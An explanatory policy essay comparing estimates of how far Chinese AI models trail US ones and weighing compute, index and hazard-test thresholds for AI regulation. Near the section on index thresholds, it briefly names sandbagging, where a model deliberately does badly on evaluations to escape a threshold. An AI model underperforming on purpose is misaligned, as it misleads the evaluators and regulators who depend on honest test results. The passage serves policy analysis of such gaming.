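Politicians find months easier to understand than odds, but the conversion requires a second statistical model. Suppose a straight line *a* + *bt* describes the best US scores over time, where *t* is the date. A Chinese model with score *s* is behind by

lag = release date − (*s* − *a*)/*b*

One can also estimate the gap without a trend line, by finding the US model with the most similar score. CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5, released in August 2025, and its trend lines also showed a US lead of roughly eight months.

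The match implies that GPT-5 scored about 800. GPT-5.5 had reached 1260 by the end of April 2026, so US scores rose by a little over 50 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals only about half a month of progress. If GPT-5's score has a similar margin, the combined margin is about 40 points, or 0.8 months.

The trend line adds more error. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with 999 points, so a line from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 would rise by only 33 points a month, and the same 40 points would equal 1.2 months. A model can also be above or below the trend when it comes out. If GPT-5 was 50 points above the trend, the line would not have reached 800 until at least a month later, and the lag would be about seven months. The V4 Pro result might therefore be better reported as a lag of seven to ten months on these tests. That range does not account for doubts about whether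 they were the right tests.

In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI explained that it fits the lines only to frontier models from OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, onwards. CAISI counts a model as frontier if it beat every earlier model from its own country. The chart has a shaded band around each line, and CAISI rejects at the 95% level any straight trend that leaves the band at any point. The band covers uncertainty about which straight line is right, but not the possibility that progress comes in jumps.

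A lag of eight months also doesn't mean that China will match today's best US model in eight months. If Chinese scores rose by 35 points a month, closing the 460-point gap to GPT-5.5 would take about 13 months. The lag would equal the catch-up time only if both countries were improving at the same rate.

The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison, because a country's lag grows by a month every month until it releases a better model, then drops suddenly. In data from Epoch AI, four leading Chinese models released between July and December 2025 all scored between 144.6 and 145.3 on the ECI, while the US frontier rose by several points. CAISI measured V4 Pro's lag at about the time of its release, when the lag was close to its smallest.

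### Why estimates of China's lag differ

CAISI interprets DeepSeek's own data as putting V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, but DeepSeek reported a larger gap. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the company's technical paper compares V4's reasoning and agentic abilities to those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and says it trails the frontier by three to six months. DeepSeek's estimate therefore differs from CAISI's by two to five months, rather than the six implied by CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's data.

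Even that may exaggerate the difference in measured capability. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150 on the ECI and GPT-5.2 at 152.0, with an interval from 148.8 to 157.2. The lag changes by four months depending on whether V4 Pro is matched to GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, but the two models are only 2 points apart. Estimating a lag by matching models is imprecise whenever the frontier has barely moved for a few months.

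Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro is well within that range, although Epoch AI's average covers many releases and is not specific to V4 Pro. Individual scores are uncertain here too. The interval for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, is about 6 points wide, or more than five months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the recent frontier.

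Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 52 points at release, behind another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, with 54. It did not convert the scores into months of lag. An analyst estimating China's lag would normally use the best Chinese model, and which model that is could depend on the index.

Other estimates compare different things. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* attributes its four-month figure to a Mozilla report. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a range of 3 to 12 months, according to a Chinese version of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Even the highest and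 lowest of these figures could be right for particular models and skills.

Test settings explain some of the remaining differences. CAISI ran every model on agentic tests with the same token budget and the same simple software, which it says is why its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Equal token budgets are fair in one sense, but a user who cares about cost might give a cheap model more attempts. Prompts can matter just as much. In the GLM-5.2 tests, maths scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. This is a large effect near the top of the scale, where a fall from 97% to 90% would lower a model's index score by about 220 points if all the questions were equally hard.

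### The dispute over who chose the tests

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. It notes that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it roughly constant.

CAISI is part of a government whose political leaders openly want American AI to win. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." That statement gives readers reason to think the agency had an interest in the result.

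CAISI has good answers to the more specific charge of cherry-picking. It committed to its benchmark suite in advance, so it could not have dropped tests on which V4 Pro did well. It used the developer's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, which makes a configuration error less likely. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, a result that favours DeepSeek.

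An agency that commits to a suite in advance could still bias it by choosing tests that it expects US models to do well on. Private tests make this bias harder to check for. CAISI had not yet released a detailed description of PortBench when it published the V4 Pro results, so outsiders could not judge whether the benchmark's tasks favoured one developer's methods. Publishing the tasks would let outsiders check them, but it would also ruin the test, because developers could train their models on them. A better solution would be to let an evaluator from a third country inspect the tasks and run them independently.

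The apparent disagreement over whether the gap is widening may come from the scales. Suppose a US model and a Chinese model score 60% and 50% on one set of tests, and their successors score 95% and 85%. The gap is 10 percentage points both times, but the ratio of the US model's odds of success to the Chinese model's rises from 1.5 to 3.4. An average would show a constant gap, while a scale based on odds would show a growing one. Artificial Analysis replaces tests before most scores get that high, so this effect probably explains only part of the disagreement.

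### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI has changed its method between reports. In November 2025, it called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, based on tests of cyber, software, science and maths. The V4 Pro suite added abstract reasoning. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 used 15 benchmarks. It dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

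CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It had matched the earlier V4 Pro to GPT-5, which suggests more progress between the two models than most of their individual scores show. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about 2 percentage points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks used to test both models. The exception is the cyber test CTF-Archive, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%. Some of the apparent gain may come from dropping ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points.

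CAISI also fitted a separate scale for cyber capabilities, on which GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, a model released only about four months earlier. A policymaker worried about cyberattacks should use this four-month lag, since the overall lag would overstate how far behind GLM-5.2 is in cyber capabilities.

For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the leading US models without their system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. This is the right way to compare what the models can do, but it is less helpful for comparing what an attacker can get. The public versions of the US models have these safeguards, whereas anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can run it without them. The gap in dangerous capabilities available to attackers could therefore be smaller than the chart suggests, or even favour the Chinese model.

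The next assessment, two weeks later, covered only cyber. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind the best US models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Moonshot had claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best US models, such as Claude Fable. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on 20 of 41 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

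Kimi K3's place on the cyber scale is less certain than other models' because UK AISI and CAISI estimated it from ExploitBench alone. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and they published within a week of its release. According to Huxiu, the Center for a New American Security wants official assessments within 72 hours, which would probably mean relying on even fewer tests. In this case, the individual results were more informative than the aggregate, because a security team can do more with knowing that Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts than with its position on a chart.

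### What the law uses now

Lawmakers have mostly based regulatory thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to meet extra duties, including evaluations and incident reports. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning.

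The EU law does allow regulators to use benchmarks. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, and Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider, including the model's size, data, compute, number of users, and "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities". The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators to the rules as technology changes. Neither law names an aggregate index, and no other law in force appears to do so.

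Compute is a poor guide to capability when models differ in age or efficiency. Epoch AI lists both estimated compute and ECI scores:

| Model | Estimated training compute | ECI | Above the EU line? | Above California's line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 | No | No |
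| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | Yes | No |

The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but if they are roughly right, California's threshold covers Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which has a higher ECI. The EU's presumption covers GPT-4 but not two Chinese models that score almost 20 points higher. An ECI threshold of 140 would have sorted these five models by capability much better.

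### Compute, an index or a test for the hazard

Capability is only one thing a legal threshold has to get right. The table compares the three main options on five others.

| | Training compute | Aggregate index | Hazard-specific test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before release? | Yes, and roughly known before training | Only if evaluators get early access | Only if evaluators get early access |
| Hard to game? | Fairly, but copying another model's abilities needs little compute | No, if it uses public or developer-reported results | Fairly, if the tasks are private and evaluators run them |
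| Stable when refitted? | Yes, since nothing is refitted | No, unless the version is frozen | Yes, if the tasks and scoring stay the same |
| Relevant to the harm? | Weakly | Somewhat, but it can miss specialised models | Most directly |
| Open to appeal? | Yes, through training records | With difficulty | Yes, through a repeat test, though private tasks limit scrutiny |

The biggest advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can usually tell months ahead whether the law will apply, because it has to plan its computing budget before training starts. But it can't know a model's index score until the model exists.

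Compute thresholds are also becoming easier to avoid. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. The House Homeland Security Committee says much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a compute threshold would miss some of the models that most concern the committee.

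A legal threshold based on an index would give developers a reason to score low. They could decline to publish results, or release a model with its strongest settings switched off and enable them later. They could also try to keep a model out of the ECI by making sure it had too few scores to qualify. The model itself could deliberately do badly on tests, which evaluators call sandbagging. Hazard-specific tests have the same weakness, but evaluators can look closely at a few dozen attempts for signs that a model isn't trying.

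Appeals would also be harder under an index threshold than under a compute threshold. If a regulator says a company used more than 10²⁵ operations, the company can produce its records and dispute the calculation. To challenge an ECI of 151 when the threshold is 150, it would have to dispute other companies' scores, the difficulty of 59 benchmarks and the shape of the fitted curve. A court might reasonably question why a company's legal duties should depend on a competitor's score on a benchmark such as chess puzzles.

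A hazard-specific test is therefore the best basis for the final decision. As discussed earlier, there is still no direct proof that a general index predicts how much a model would help an attacker. But testing every model for every hazard would be expensive, so regulators also need a cheap way to choose which models to test.

### When a refit moves a model across the line

The Artificial Analysis index shows the drift problem clearly, because the company has published scores for the same April release of V4 Pro on several versions of the index. V4 Pro initially scored 52, but Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 44 on version 4.1, which had harder agentic tests. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0420 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424* lists V4 Pro at 45 on version 4.1.1, and the company's *Grok 4.3 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424* lists it at 31 on version 4.3.

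| Version | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 52 | 54 | – |
| 4.1 (June) | 44 | 43 | – |
| 4.1.1 (August) | 45 | – | 63 |
| 4.3 | 31 | – | 51 |

A law with a threshold of 50 would have covered V4 Pro in April but not in June, although the model had not changed. Scores had also fallen when version 4.0 came out, with top models going from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Small updates change scores less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported only a slight increase from version 4.1.1.

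Adjusting the threshold for each version of the index would not always solve the problem. In April, a threshold of 53 would have covered Kimi K2.6 but not V4 Pro. In June, V4 Pro scored higher on the new version, so any threshold that covered Kimi K2.6 would also have covered V4 Pro.

ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, but such percentages also depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 29% below Claude Opus 5 on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis' index and 39% below it on version 4.3 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Opus 5 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424*), although neither model had changed.

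A fitted index like the ECI drifts less because it adjusts for harder tests, but old models' scores still shift a little when new results come in. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o3 at 146.76 in the data behind its comparison of the US and China, and at 147.06 in the data behind its frontier trend. The difference is trivial for research, but a law with a threshold of 147 would cover o3 only at the higher score.

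### Thresholds that can survive a refit

The simplest remedy is to freeze a version of the index for legal purposes. The regulator would fix the benchmarks, their weights, the test settings and, for a fitted index, every difficulty and slope parameter. It could then score new models on that scale without changing the scores of old ones. Artificial Analysis says it already does something similar with one component, freezing a model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model joins the index.

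A frozen version of the index will eventually saturate, so the law should specify when the regulator must replace it. Before switching, the regulator could score the same few dozen models on both versions and publish which ones would cross the threshold as a result. Models already on the market could keep their status until someone tests them again. The law would also have to identify exact releases, since different releases can share a name. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports that DeepSeek's improved V4 Pro, released in August, scored 53 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, 8 points above the April release.

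Intervals would help with close cases, but the law has to specify which end counts. If the threshold on CAISI's scale were 820, V4 Pro's score of 800 would be below it, but the top of its interval, 828, would be above it. Using the top of the interval makes sense if the only consequence is more testing. That choice also gives developers a reason to cooperate, because a model with few results has a wide interval and is more likely to cross the threshold. For expensive obligations, it would be fairer to require the bottom of the interval to be above the threshold.

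Another option is a **relative line**, such as within 15 points of the best model. The EU AI Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" is somewhat similar, since it refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Relative gaps can be more stable than scores. Between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, V4 Pro lost 14 points, but its distance from Opus 5 changed by only 2. The drawback is that a model can fall below the line because a competitor released a better one, without becoming any safer. A model that could help someone attack a hospital last year probably still can, even if it is now far behind the frontier.

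Whatever threshold a government chooses, it should use the index only to trigger closer testing. A model could qualify for testing through high compute, a high index score or credible evidence of a specific danger, and the results of tests for specific hazards would then determine its legal duties. Testing a model unnecessarily would take a few weeks of evaluators' time, which is much easier to justify than a mistaken ban. A low index score should never exempt a model from testing, because an index can badly underrate specialised models.
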